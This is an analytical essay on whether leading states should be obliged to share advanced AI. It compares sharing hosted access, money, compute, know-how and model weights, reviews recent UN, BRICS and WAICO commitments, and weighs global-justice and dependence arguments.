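# Should states be obliged to share advanced AI technology?

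## What it would mean to oblige states to share AI

The question of whether states should have a duty to share advanced artificial intelligence (AI) arises because a few leading states, at present chiefly the United States and China, host the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Nearly every other country depends on those companies for access. According to figures given by a speaker at a United Nations meeting, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China produced 35, and those in the rest of the world produced 13. The United States also held roughly 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China held 15%.

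An obligation to share AI would be a binding duty of a state to make AI technology available to other states. No AI treaty so far appears to contain such a duty, so it would have to be created. Leading states have responded to common calls to spread the gains from AI with programmes of their own, but nearly all of this help is voluntary. A state can stop helping, and nobody has a claim against it if it does. Supporters of an obligation argue that global justice requires sharing and that it is dangerous to depend on a few states for something essential. They also hope that states with assured access would have less reason to race for the technology. Critics reply that sharing would spread dangerous capabilities, that companies would invest less, and that states would neither join such a scheme nor comply with it.

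### Who owes what, to whom, and on what condition

"States should share AI" is too vague to accept or reject until it specifies who must share what, with whom, and on what conditions.

A duty to share advanced AI would most obviously fall on the leading state, but private companies usually own the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with a copy and enough computing power run it. A government with a duty to deliver weights would therefore have to buy them or pass a law compelling the company to hand them over. A much weaker duty would only require the government not to obstruct sharing, which could mean lifting its export controls, the rules that forbid or license the supply of a technology to foreigners. A government could fulfil that weaker duty while nobody abroad received anything, because the company preferred not to sell or asked too high a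 price. People who argue about sharing often confuse the two duties.

The recipient states, meaning those owed the technology, could be all states, only those below some income level, only the members of a treaty, or only those that promise not to build frontier AI themselves. The choice tends to follow from the reason for sharing. Someone worried about poverty will look at income, while someone worried about an AI race will look at which states could plausibly enter one.

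A duty to share AI would have to specify both what states must share and how advanced it must be. If the duty covered only "AI models", a state could comply by sharing a model that everyone else had stopped using. A serious text would need something like a maximum age for models or an amount of computing power per year, and because the field moves so fast, the drafters would also have to say who revises the figure.

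A duty to share can also be conditional, meaning that it holds only while the recipient keeps its own commitments, such as admitting inspectors or not passing copies to third parties. If the giver alone decides whether the recipient has broken those commitments, the duty is worth little more than a licence that the giver can cancel when relations worsen.

An obligation to share AI could require very different things of states. A treaty might forbid leading states from blocking the sale of AI services to any other member, or it might require each leading state to give every member the weights of its best model once a year. Someone could consistently support the first obligation and think the second reckless.

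A moral duty to share AI would bind states whether or not they had signed a treaty. Philosophers divide moral duties into perfect ones, which a particular party can claim (as a lender can claim repayment), and imperfect ones, which leave some freedom over whom to help and how much. The view that rich countries ought to do something about inequality in AI supports, by itself, only an imperfect duty. It takes more argument to show that a particular state owes a particular technology to another.

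A treaty duty comes from consent. A state that ratifies a treaty must perform it in good faith, and a breach gives the other parties legal grounds to complain, to suspend their own performance in serious cases, or to go to a tribunal if the treaty provides one. A state might have a legal duty to share without a moral one, for example if it signed a treaty purely for advantage, or it might morally owe something it has never agreed to in law. So a moral argument shows at most that states ought to accept a legal duty. States have already accepted duties to transfer technology in treaties on other subjects. The strength of such a duty depends on the treaty's wording. A party that "shall provide" technology must supply it, one that "shall endeavour to facilitate" its transfer must make an effort, and one that the text merely "encourages" to share is free not to.

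Technology already crosses borders in several ways that differ from an obligation to share. A seller can refuse to sell, a donor can stop giving, and a state that breaks a public pledge faces only embarrassment. A company that releases an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download for free, doesn't owe anyone the next version. (A state could meet an obligation by requiring such releases, but its rivals would get the models too.) Forced technology transfer, as trade officials call it, is the hardest practice to distinguish from an obligation to share. A government makes foreign investors hand technology to a local partner as a condition of entering its market, as the United States has long accused China of doing. The host government puts the pressure on a company, which can escape it by staying at home. Under an obligation to share, the duty falls on the company's own government,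 whether or not the company wants to do business abroad.

### Five things a state could hand over

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), from the research institute the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), is the fullest attempt to sort the options. It defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and accelerate international access to AI's economic or broader social benefits. The term covers both money and technology, and both voluntary and required efforts. The paper sorts these efforts by the stage of production at which sharing occurs. A state or company can share the resources used to develop AI (computing power, data, skilled people, information about training methods), access to finished systems, or the financial proceeds.

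This sorting is slightly too coarse for a question about duties, because its second class, access, includes both using a model on its provider's servers and downloading the model's weights. A provider can quickly end access to its servers but can't take back weights that have been downloaded. This section therefore uses five categories: hosted access, money, compute, know-how and weights. GovAI lists data as a separate resource, but it is much like know-how, in that the giver still has it after sharing it.

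Imagine a middle-income country of thirty million people with several good universities, one modest data centre, and a power grid that often fails outside the capital. Its health ministry wants an AI assistant that rural nurses can consult on their phones in the national language.

Suppose the country first receives hosted access, the use of a model that stays on its provider's servers. The ministry's programmers connect an app to the model through an application programming interface (API), a channel through which one program sends requests to another. Nurses could be using the app within weeks. The country needs no specialised chips and hardly any AI experts, but the nurses need an internet connection, and about a third of the world's population has no reliable one. In sub-Saharan Africa, 37% of people were online in 2023, according to figures collected by Dennis and colleagues. Each answer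 uses some of the provider's computing capacity, but the provider never hands over the model itself. It can also cut the nurses off, or replace the version that the ministry tested with another. Companies already restrict access by country. In January 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were all closed to users in Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria. Governments can restrict access too, as the United States did when it cut off foreign access in June 2026.

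Another option is to give the country money. Its advantage over everything else on the list is that the government can spend it on whatever it needs most, which may be more nurses or electricity. For the same reason, Dennis and colleagues think recipients may value money above goods of equal worth. But money won't get the country AI of its own if an export control covers the chips or the company won't sell its weights at any price. The giver loses what it pays and can hardly recover what the recipient has spent, but it can always withhold the next instalment.

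One way to share compute (the specialised chips, data centres and power used to train and run AI) is to ship a country a few hundred chips to install. The country can then run open-weight models within its borders and fine-tune them, which means training them a little further on new material, such as conversations between nurses and doctors in the national language. Its universities can use the machines at night. It still cannot build a frontier model. GovAI's report gives estimates of $78 million for the compute that trained GPT-4 and $191 million for Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. The giver also loses the use of the chips it sends. Nobody is likely to take them back after a dispute, but their maker can refuse to supply spare parts and software updates, and the hardware will be out of date in a few years anyway.

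In the other form, the chips stay abroad and the country rents or borrows time on them through the cloud. It can do much the same work without running a data centre. GovAI sees an advantage in the provider's ability to grant, adjust or withdraw cloud compute as needed. This benefits the provider, but it is also the main reason the health ministry would want a data centre at home.

Know-how means the methods, code and practical experience needed to train and run a model. If twenty engineers from a leading developer spent a year at the receiving country's best university and brought their training code, local staff would learn how to clean data, keep a long training run going when chips fail, and test whether a model gives dangerous advice. The developer would give up only its engineers' time and its exclusive hold on the knowledge. It could not take the knowledge back, but the country could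 lose it if the trained people left. Dennis and colleagues cite a finding that in 2022 only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India had stayed there. They also point out that published training methods are of little use to developers who lack the chips and data to apply them.

The final form of sharing is to hand over the model's weights. Suppose the model has a trillion weights of one byte each. The whole model is then one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Running it is harder, because the chips must hold the entire file in fast memory to answer quickly. A machine with eight chips of 141 gigabytes each has 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves a little room for the conversations, and a national service would need many such machines. Once it has them, the ministry can run the model without anyone's permission or a connection abroad, adapt it as it likes, and keep the version it has tested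 for as long as it wants. The giver keeps its own copy but loses exclusivity, which may be worth a great deal commercially and militarily. It also cannot reverse the transfer, because even if one copy is deleted, it cannot be sure that no others remain.

However, a model's weights become outdated as newer models are released. A duty to hand over weights once is therefore a smaller obligation than it first seems, and smaller than a duty to hand over every new generation.

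| What the giver shares | What the recipient can do with it | Does the giver lose the use of it? | Can the giver take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Use the model and build applications on it, within the provider's terms | Only the computing capacity that serves the recipient | Yes, at once |
| Money | Buy any AI goods that are for sale, or something else entirely | Yes | Only future payments |
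| Compute, as delivered chips | Run and fine-tune models at home; train smaller ones | Yes | Hardly, though suppliers can stop parts and updates |
| Compute, through the cloud | The same, on machines abroad | Yes, while the loan lasts | Yes, at once |
| Know-how | Train and run models, given chips and data | No, only exclusivity and the experts' time | No |
| Weights | Run, study and alter the model, given chips | No, only exclusivity | No |

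The last column matters because a conditional obligation works only if the giver can still withhold something when the recipient breaks its word, which favours hosted access and cloud compute. A recipient that fears being cut off would instead want weights, know-how and chips on its own territory. One possible compromise is to deliver weights in scheduled instalments, so that a recipient in breach keeps the last version but does not get the next. This is good enough only if the old model remains useful enough to an honest recipient without allowing a dishonest one to do too much harm.

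The entries also depend on one another, so a state could meet a narrow duty and achieve almost nothing. A recipient cannot run a model's weights without chips, and it cannot make good use of chips without engineers and enough electricity, which many countries would struggle to supply. Anyone who drafts an obligation has to decide whether the state owes a thing, such as chips, or a result, such as the recipient's ability to run a capable model in its own country. A result is far more demanding because it depends partly on the recipient.

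### Three motives for sharing

Dennis and colleagues find three motives behind the calls for benefit sharing, and each favours sharing different things. One is economic growth and social development in low- and middle-income countries. For that aim, cheap hosted access and money may work very well, and a health ministry has no special reason to care where the servers are. Price does matter, though. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, or $240 a year, which is at least a fifth of average annual income in the countries that the World Bank classes as low-income.

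Another motive is technological self-determination, which the GovAI report defines as a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and needs, without undue outside control. Hosted access serves this aim badly, and might even set it back if the country lets its own projects lapse because the foreign service is so convenient. Compute, skills and adaptable models would help more.

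The remaining motive is the self-interest of the leading states, which may share AI to win markets for their companies, to gather allies, or to get other states to join safety agreements or enforce export controls against a rival. The report gives two examples. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 includes shared benefits among its principles, and in 2024 the United States pledged $100 million for capacity-building and wider access in developing countries through its Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI. Self-interest best explains why states share AI now, but it also makes sharing unreliable, because their interests can change.

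Having a motive to share AI does not create a duty to share it, and the GovAI paper leaves open which responsibilities fall on which actors. It does come close to explaining why somebody might want a duty. It warns that a leading state could renege on its commitments, leaving a country that had planned around the promised help more vulnerable than if nobody had promised anything. The paper's hypothetical country could have trained its own engineers in the meantime. The paper concludes that sharing for the sake of self-determination will probably need mechanisms of commitment and accountability. A treaty obligation is one such mechanism, though a fund paid in advance or chips already delivered would provide some of the same assurance without a treaty.

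The same report raises a more basic objection, that sharing may be redundant. Software spreads more easily than machinery, and commercial chatbots were already available in most countries by early 2025. If the nurses will get their assistant through the market anyway, a duty to share adds little for them. But the market mostly supplies hosted access, on terms the seller can change. Redundancy is therefore a fair objection to a duty that aims at growth, but a weaker one if the aim is self-determination.

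### What states have promised so far

The existing promises fall well short of a duty to hand over technology. The reasons differ from promise to promise and are clearest from the wording and legal form of each.

The main texts at the United Nations are General Assembly resolutions. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted a resolution proposed by the United States on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, and in July one proposed by China on cooperation in AI capacity-building. In September it adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation annexed to the Pact for the Future. All three favour help for developing countries, but under the UN Charter the Assembly can only make recommendations to states on such matters. When UN texts of this type mention technology transfer, they also usually add "on mutually agreed terms", which means the technology's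 owner may refuse.

The Compact asked the Secretary-General for voluntary ways to finance AI capacity-building. The United Nations report on that subject lists compute, data sets and AI models among the foundations that countries need, which would cover most of the five objects above. eTrade for all reports that António Guterres, then Secretary-General, told the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026 that the target was $3 billion, less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue. Spread over a hundred countries, that would be $30 million each, which is well under half of the estimated compute bill for GPT-4 but could pay for a good deal of training and some shared machines.

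Work on people and institutions has advanced faster than funding. In July 2026, according to Inter Press Service, Guterres confirmed that more than 20 countries, including China, had agreed to contribute to a UN-supported network for AI capacity-building. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) records that the network had 27 centres in five regions by November. In the terms used above, this is mainly know-how. At a summit in Geneva, Guterres also listed "locked-in access" to AI for developing countries among the priorities for global rules, according to a United Nations account. Access that a provider could not withdraw would be close to an obligation in the full sense, but so far it is one official's request.

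*AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) counts 88 adopters of the declaration from the February summit in India, including the two leading states, the United States and China, and lists democratising AI resources among its themes. In the preamble, the participants affirm that AI's promise "is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity" (AI Impact Summit, 2026). This is a strong moral statement, but it gives nobody a legal claim, and CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) describes the principles as voluntary. That is probably part of why the two rivals could both sign.

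BRICS, a group of eleven states that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, has also addressed access to AI. Its leaders unanimously adopted a 140-point declaration in New Delhi on 12 September 2026 (*BRICS Declaration 2026*, 2026). In one sentence, quoted in full in Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026), they "note" that cooperation in "enhancing accessibility of AI resources" would be essential, along with safety, energy efficiency and several other aims, for a just and prosperous future of all countries. The sentence doesn't commit any member to act, not even China, the only member that is a leading state. The leaders did commit themselves to implement an earlier statement on the global governance of AI, whose adoption BRICS (2025) had welcomed, but that is also a leaders' statement rather than a treaty. The declaration also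 calls for a "sovereign and self-reliant digital ecosystem", which shows a wish for independence but doesn't oblige any member to fund it.

The only recent text in the form of a treaty grew out of a Chinese proposal, which Gokce (2026) dates to July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based there. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the signatories, alongside China. The aims that Xinhua reports are international cooperation and global governance, AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", and joint contribution for shared benefit. Such an agreement can bind its members, but neither account of the signing describes a duty to supply models,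 chips or know-how. Members could perhaps add one later, since an organisation with a secretariat and regular meetings is a natural place to negotiate it. The duty would bind only those who accepted it, and the United States is not among the signatories that Xinhua names.

President Xi Jinping of China has also offered other countries AI-based weather systems and training in AI. Training gives people know-how that nobody can take back. A weather system is valuable to a country with cyclones or failing harvests, but using one does not teach people to build another. China chooses what to offer and to whom, and the recipients have no grounds for complaint if it stops.

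The American programme is more openly commercial. President Donald Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications for foreign buyers. The government promotes the packages it selects and can support them with federal loans and guarantees. Export controls continue to apply. Our imagined country could benefit from this, and might get a working data centre sooner than from any UN fund. But it would still be a customer, with the rights in its contract, and the American government would not have promised to sell to the country next door. Public finance for such sales predates the programme. Dennis and colleagues report that the Export-Import Bank of the United States authorised nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help foreign buyers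 pay for American AI.

The latest chance to agree on something stronger was the special summit on AI safety that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. Goldberg wrote beforehand, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, that the goal was to find practical ways to work together, not to negotiate formal rules. The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants also proposed that countries get a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work. This was the meeting's most concrete idea. For a country with an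 unreliable grid, a share in a neighbour's data centre may well be better than one of its own. The region would also control whether the computing power stayed on, at least if it owned the chips.

Guterres used the summit to call for a multilateral framework on AI risk within a year. Most of the items he listed for it concern testing, standards, transparency and independent oversight. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), he also called for support "so that every country can put them into practice". This is the only item that would require anyone to give anything, and it offers help with safety measures rather than AI itself. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed when asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a frontier model in an emergency, and called it a condition of the sale. Even the head of a small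 state, at a summit on these inequalities, framed her demand as a buyer's right to stop using the product rather than a right to have it.

The Call to Action also has no funding yet. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* calls the text a political appeal without firm financial commitments and notes that it names no donors for the proposed $3 billion fund. The newspaper found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

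## The argument from global justice

Supporters of the argument from global justice hold that rich states have a moral duty to share AI, even though nobody has a legal duty to pay into the UN's proposed fund. They reason that poor people would gain a great deal and the givers would lose little. Many governments now make some version of this claim. Bangladesh's foreign minister counted 128 delegations that raised AI at the UN's annual debate, up from five delegations four years earlier (The Straits Times, *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*, 2026). Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Security Council that new technology must not "reproduce the economic imbalances of previous decades".

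Speeches tend to leave the steps of the argument unstated. Written out, they are roughly these:

1. AI will bring large gains in income, health and education.
2. Unless leading states share it, poor countries will miss much of those gains.
3. Sharing costs the holder little, because someone who copies a model leaves the original intact.
4. Anyone who can greatly help people in need at small cost has a duty to do so, including across borders.
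5. So leading states have a duty to share advanced AI with poor countries.

Supporters often add that people around the world supplied the data and labour behind AI, and that everyone has a human right to benefit from science. Neither point depends on premise 3, because an obligation based on either would still hold if sharing the technology were burdensome.

Even if every premise is true, the conclusion does not follow. Premise 4 establishes a duty to help, but the conclusion is a duty to help by sharing advanced AI technology. If electricity or cash would do more good for the same cost, the premises support giving those instead.

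### How large the gains might be

The most detailed global estimate is in *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and other economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). They scored countries on how much of their work AI could affect, how ready their institutions, skills and networks are, and how easily they can get the technology. They then converted the scores into productivity gains for a model of the world economy. Over ten years, world output rises by nearly 4% in the optimistic scenario and 1.3% in the cautious one. The United States gains 5.6% and 1.9% respectively, and advanced economies as a group gain up to twice as much as low-income countries. Access explains only part of this difference, because up to 60% of jobs in advanced economies are highly exposed to AI, against 26% in low-income countries, where more people farm. The economists describe their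 results as scenarios rather than forecasts. Their model doesn't explicitly include unemployment, and it relies on assumptions about how fast each region adopts AI.

The range is wider for the poorest region, sub-Saharan Africa. *Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026), also for the IMF, estimates that AI could raise productivity there by 0.2% to 2.1% over a decade. At the upper end, the region's output would be about 4% higher. The low figure assumes present conditions, with unreliable power, costly internet and few skilled workers. *Africa Can Grow Faster With AI* (Inter Press Service, 2026), which summarises the research, calls the resulting gain "little more than a rounding error". The high figure assumes better conditions for AI and faster adoption across more of the economy. According to Schindler and colleagues, the region does not need to be at the technological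 frontier to reach the high figure.

The World Bank is far more hopeful. Its *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) claims that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if governments quickly close the gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions. As a claim about income, this is hard to square with the IMF's numbers. If income per person would otherwise grow by 1% a year, it would multiply by about 2.7 in a century, and reaching that level in ten years would require growth of more than 10% a year. The IMF team's best case for Africa adds roughly half a percentage point. The Bank may have services such as medicine and schooling in mind, where a cheap tool could make up for missing specialists. Its figures on jobs are more useful. It estimates that AI could meaningfully boost the productivity of 16.2%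 of jobs in developing countries, close to the 18.7% in rich countries, and that only 4.5% are at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in rich countries.

AI could also leave poor countries worse off than they are now. The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* from UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) warns that automation may undermine their advantage in cheap labour. This risk makes the moral case for sharing AI more urgent, but sharing is not obviously the remedy, because a call-centre worker who loses her job to a model gains little if her government has a copy of it.

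All of these estimates could be too low. Dennis and colleagues point out that nobody can yet rule out much larger growth if AI becomes a very cheap substitute for human labour. In that case the gains would far exceed what premise 1 requires, and missing out would be a catastrophe. On present evidence, a poor country could gain almost nothing or quite a lot, and much of the difference depends on things other than the model.

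### Would poor countries miss out without a duty?

The World Bank's *From predictions to practice* puts AI use in middle-income countries at a quarter of the level in high-income ones, and describes it as barely starting in low-income countries. But companies already sell chatbots in most of the world, so a refusal to share can't be the whole explanation for the gap.

Cerutti and colleagues tested the effect of access to AI. When they restricted it, the United States gained more than three times as much as low-income countries. When they instead improved poorer countries' preparedness, the gap narrowed but did not close. Both access and the capacity to use AI seem to matter. However, the difference between the ratio under restricted access and the earlier ratio doesn't measure the effect of access, because the first compares low-income countries with the United States alone and the second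 compares them with all advanced economies.

The obvious objection to premise 2 is that AI spreads even when states aren't obliged to share it. Open-weight models are free to download and not far behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, put the lag at about a year in *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024) and at about three months on average in an analysis of October 2025. The two estimates are based on different measures, so the gap may not have shrunk that much. If these estimates are about right, a country that received frontier weights would be three months to a year ahead of where free models would have put it, whereas building a power line or training a class of engineers takes years.

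In November 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a 40-member body that the UN set up, took a similar view in a brief, saying that frontier models are not the only route to AI capacity. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel describes countries that use existing systems, those that run or adapt open models, and those that build their own. The panel considers the economy-wide productivity gains from frontier models still uncertain. It thinks a country can adapt a language model at modest cost with an open model, rented compute and carefully chosen local data. Data receives the least investment of the three, although it has the highest value for reuse.

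The panel's evidence on language suggests that a copy of the best model may not be enough. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises findings of large performance gaps in many underrepresented languages. In some languages with little written material, users can also get around a model's safety protections more easily. Gaurav Nayyar, who directed the World Bank's 2026 report on AI and development, told The National (2026) that models trained from scratch on local languages now outperform some other models in those languages. So the health ministry in the earlier example might get a better assistant for its rural nurses from a smaller model and a good collection of medical conversations in the national language. Leading states don't have such a collection to share, but they could fund one.

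The objection is limited because companies publish open models out of self-interest and could stop. They might also withhold the systems that matter most for purposes such as drug discovery or defending hospitals against hackers. Premise 2 therefore describes the present poorly, but it is stronger as a concern about future access, which depends on other people's decisions.

### Power, chips and engineers

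Nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa have no reliable electricity, and more than two thirds have no dependable internet, according to the World Bank. Its economists also conclude, in Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026), that debt and years of weak investment have left the poorest countries with little capacity to build the infrastructure and skills that AI needs. Model weights would be nearly worthless to a ministry without that capacity, since it could not run them. This problem already exists with free models. Schindler and colleagues warn that even where open models lower the cost of entry, the data centres and chips needed to run advanced systems may remain expensive and concentrated in few hands.

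The main difficulty with the justice argument for sharing model weights is that the people with the strongest moral claim to them live in the states least able to use them. States that could use the weights right away, such as India or Brazil, have a weaker claim on grounds of poverty, though they still have many poor citizens.

A supporter can answer that a lack of capacity is a reason to give more, just as people in a village without a well still have a claim to water. That seems right, but the duty then expands to cover power stations and engineering degrees, and most of it becomes ordinary development aid. The supporter can also cite technologies that need hardly any capacity from the user. Farming advice by text message has already produced double-digit gains in yields and incomes, as Schindler and colleagues report, and Africa largely skipped fixed telephone lines for mobile networks.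 Both examples support providing a service that somebody else runs rather than a technology that the recipient must operate. Mobile phones also spread mainly because companies found paying customers, without a treaty obliging anyone to share them.

Even in countries where AI is available, a small group may account for most of its use. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, matched samples of a million conversations with Anthropic's Claude to occupations and countries. Their index is zero when AI use is spread across high-paid and low-paid occupations in line with employment, and it approaches one when nearly all use is in the highest-paid occupations. The United States scores 0.49, while Tanzania, where fewer than 5% of workers are in professional jobs, scores 0.98. The sample covers one company's consumer website, leaves out China and business customers,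 and may overrepresent programmers. It also records only who uses Claude, though other people can benefit, such as a patient whose nurse asks about a dose. The index fell in 53 of 110 countries between November 2025 and February 2026, so the concentration may be temporary.

### What it costs to give

Premise 3 is true of the copy itself, but almost everything else a recipient needs, from chips to engineers' time, is scarce. The two large risks of sharing, lost income for the developer and harm from misuse, need separate treatment.

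Hosted access also uses chips, but perhaps not many. Suppose that 40,000 rural nurses each ask the assistant twenty questions a day, that each question and its answer use 2,000 tokens (the word fragments providers charge for), and that a million tokens cost $5. The service would cost about $2.9 million a year, or $73 per nurse. If the country received the weights instead, it would have to pay for machines, engineers and backup power before anyone could use the assistant. The weights might still be the better option if the country had many more users, or if it cared a great deal about keeping patients' data at home.

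The state's cost can also differ from the company's, because a government that compels a company to share may have to compensate it at roughly the market price. A copy that costs almost nothing to make could therefore be one of the most expensive items on the list for the government to provide.

### Do duties of justice cross borders?

Premise 4 comes almost directly from Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). Singer argues that someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even if it muddies their clothes. From this he draws the general principle that we ought to prevent very bad things when we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. He prefers a stronger version, which requires us to prevent them unless we would sacrifice something of comparable moral importance. The child's distance from us and the number of other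 people who could help make no difference. Nor would it matter who built the AI or why the recipients are poor. But the principle doesn't favor any particular means of helping, so a government that followed it would send vaccines instead of language models if vaccines saved more lives.

John Rawls argued that inequalities within a society are just only if they benefit its worst-off members. In *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), Charles Beitz replies that trade and investment have made the world a single scheme of cooperation, so the same test should apply to everyone in it. On his view, a country could have a claim to a fairer share of AI's gains even if it isn't poor enough to need rescue. Beitz also argues that no country deserves the ore or oil beneath it. That argument applies poorly to AI, because people made the models. Proposals to treat AI as a common heritage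 of mankind face the same difficulty.

In *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), Thomas Pogge argues that rich states harm the poor by imposing global rules, on patents for example, that foreseeably keep them poor, and that these states must stop doing so and compensate the victims. By this argument, a poor country has a fairly definite complaint against a state whose export controls keep it from getting AI chips. Its complaint against a company whose model it can't afford is much weaker, unless an unfair rule causes the high price or the country's poverty.

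Rawls himself refused to extend his difference principle to the world. *The Law of Peoples* (1999) recognises a duty to assist "burdened societies", which lack the political traditions, skills or resources to sustain decent institutions. The duty ends once they can sustain them. Rawls imagines two countries that start equally rich. One industrialises and the other prefers a slower life, and decades later the first is twice as wealthy. He sees no reason to tax it for the benefit of the second. The example is less persuasive for AI, since very few countries lack chips by choice. Still, the duty of assistance would require sharing some know-how and technology where weak courts, schools or clinics need them, but it would not give countries a right to keep pace with the most advanced AI.

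Thomas Nagel argues in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005) that people can claim a fair distribution only from those with whom they share a sovereign state, because the state coerces them and does so in their name. Since there is no world state, no such claim holds across borders, though Nagel accepts a humanitarian duty to relieve extreme need wherever it occurs. Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel replied that trade bodies already make rules that countries can't realistically escape, and that this creates duties somewhere between charity and full equality.

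So even the two sceptics do not reject premise 4 for people in severe deprivation, whom Singer mainly had in mind, and the dispute is about whether it holds for everyone else. All five philosophers can find a reason to help if patients in the imagined country are dying of conditions that a well-advised nurse could treat. Beitz offers the most support for helping the country if it wants its own AI industry, while Rawls and Nagel offer almost none.

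### Data, labour and the right to science

Supporters argue that countries in the Global South are entitled to a share of advanced AI and should not have to rely on generosity. UNCTAD notes that many of these countries supply essential inputs to AI, from content moderation to rare-earth metals. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that a contractor for OpenAI had paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label violent and abusive text. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) question the term "benefit-sharing" itself. They argue that "sharing" may mirror dependency, and that calling the profits "benefits" seems to deny their extractive roots.

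Workers whom a company underpaid have a real grievance, but it most naturally entitles them to better pay from the company, and it is unclear why their government should receive a model on their behalf. The argument from data holds that people deserve a share of AI because developers trained it on their writing. The largest shares would then go to those who wrote the most, who are disproportionately English speakers in rich countries. Fan and Nguyen suspect that AI serves a narrower range of occupations in countries without English as an official language because the training data contains little of their institutional knowledge. The poorest people get the least from AI partly because they contributed the least data. A supporter could say instead that the data was a joint inheritance and that its products should be open to all. This is a better argument, and it favours open weights, but it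 gives the poor no special claim.

The right to science has a firmer legal basis. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) recognises everyone's right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications". Under Article 2, each party must take steps towards the Covenant's rights, including through international assistance and cooperation, to the maximum of its available resources. In General Comment 25 (2020), the UN committee that monitors the treaty counts material products, such as vaccines, and scientific knowledge among the benefits covered by Article 15. The committee also urges developed states to support research, training and collaboration in developing countries.

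The right falls well short of a duty to deliver AI. China has ratified the Covenant, but the United States signed it in 1977 and never ratified it, so Article 15 does not bind the country with most of the frontier developers. The committee's comments carry authority but are not law. People hold the right mainly against their own governments. When states negotiated a complaints procedure for the Covenant in the 2000s, several rich ones, including Britain, Canada and France, described international assistance as a moral obligation rather than a legal entitlement. Article 15 also protects authors' interests in their own scientific work, although the committee distinguishes this from ordinary corporate intellectual property. At present, the right probably gives a poor country at most a good argument for published research, scientific training and affordable applications in fields like health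 and farming.

### Which object the argument supports

For the poorest countries, the justice argument supports cheap hosted services and the money to make them usable. Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, says that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit. The Bank recommends that they adopt available tools, then adapt them, and only later advance towards the frontier. Its *World Development Report 2026* adds that importing tools is not enough unless they are adapted to local languages and institutions. This suggests that the argument also supports help with know-how and local data and, for countries with working universities, access to shared or rented compute.

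Where the nurses' assistant is for sale at a fair price, giving a health ministry money does at least as well as giving it the assistant. The ministry could buy the assistant itself, or hire more nurses if the assistant turned out to be useless in the national language. The $2.9 million that the assistant costs each year would pay about 580 more nurses at $5,000 each. There are already 40,000, so the assistant is the better purchase if it makes them more than about 1.5% more effective, before counting phones, connections and training. That is a low threshold. Fan and Nguyen use estimates that advising on drug interactions takes 71 minutes without AI and about ten with it, although these times were generated by a model, not measured.

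The case for giving technology instead of money rests on situations where money can't buy it, or where donors will share a model but not give cash. Copying a model's weights needn't take money from other aid, such as vaccines, so the gift can be worthwhile without doing more good than the same sum in cash. This advantage is greatest for superseded models, which have lost most of their commercial value, so a duty to publish their weights would fit premise 3 better than a duty to share the newest models. Such a duty would add little while companies keep voluntarily releasing good open models, but a great deal if they stopped.

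## The argument from dependence on a few states

A country that can afford all the AI it wants may still object to buying it from a state that can stop the supply. France or South Korea can make this objection as easily as a poor country can. Those who make it argue that states are coming to need frontier AI for their hospitals, banks and defences, and that one or two governments can cut them off at will. They consider living under such a power a wrong in itself, even if nobody ever uses it, and conclude that leading states ought to share the technology because doing so would remove that power.

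In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) describe a choice between dependency and weakness. A leading state could copy the sensitive data that other countries send to its models, degrade their service, or keep the best capabilities for itself. But a country that limits its use of foreign AI to avoid these risks may fall behind in productivity, science and military strength.

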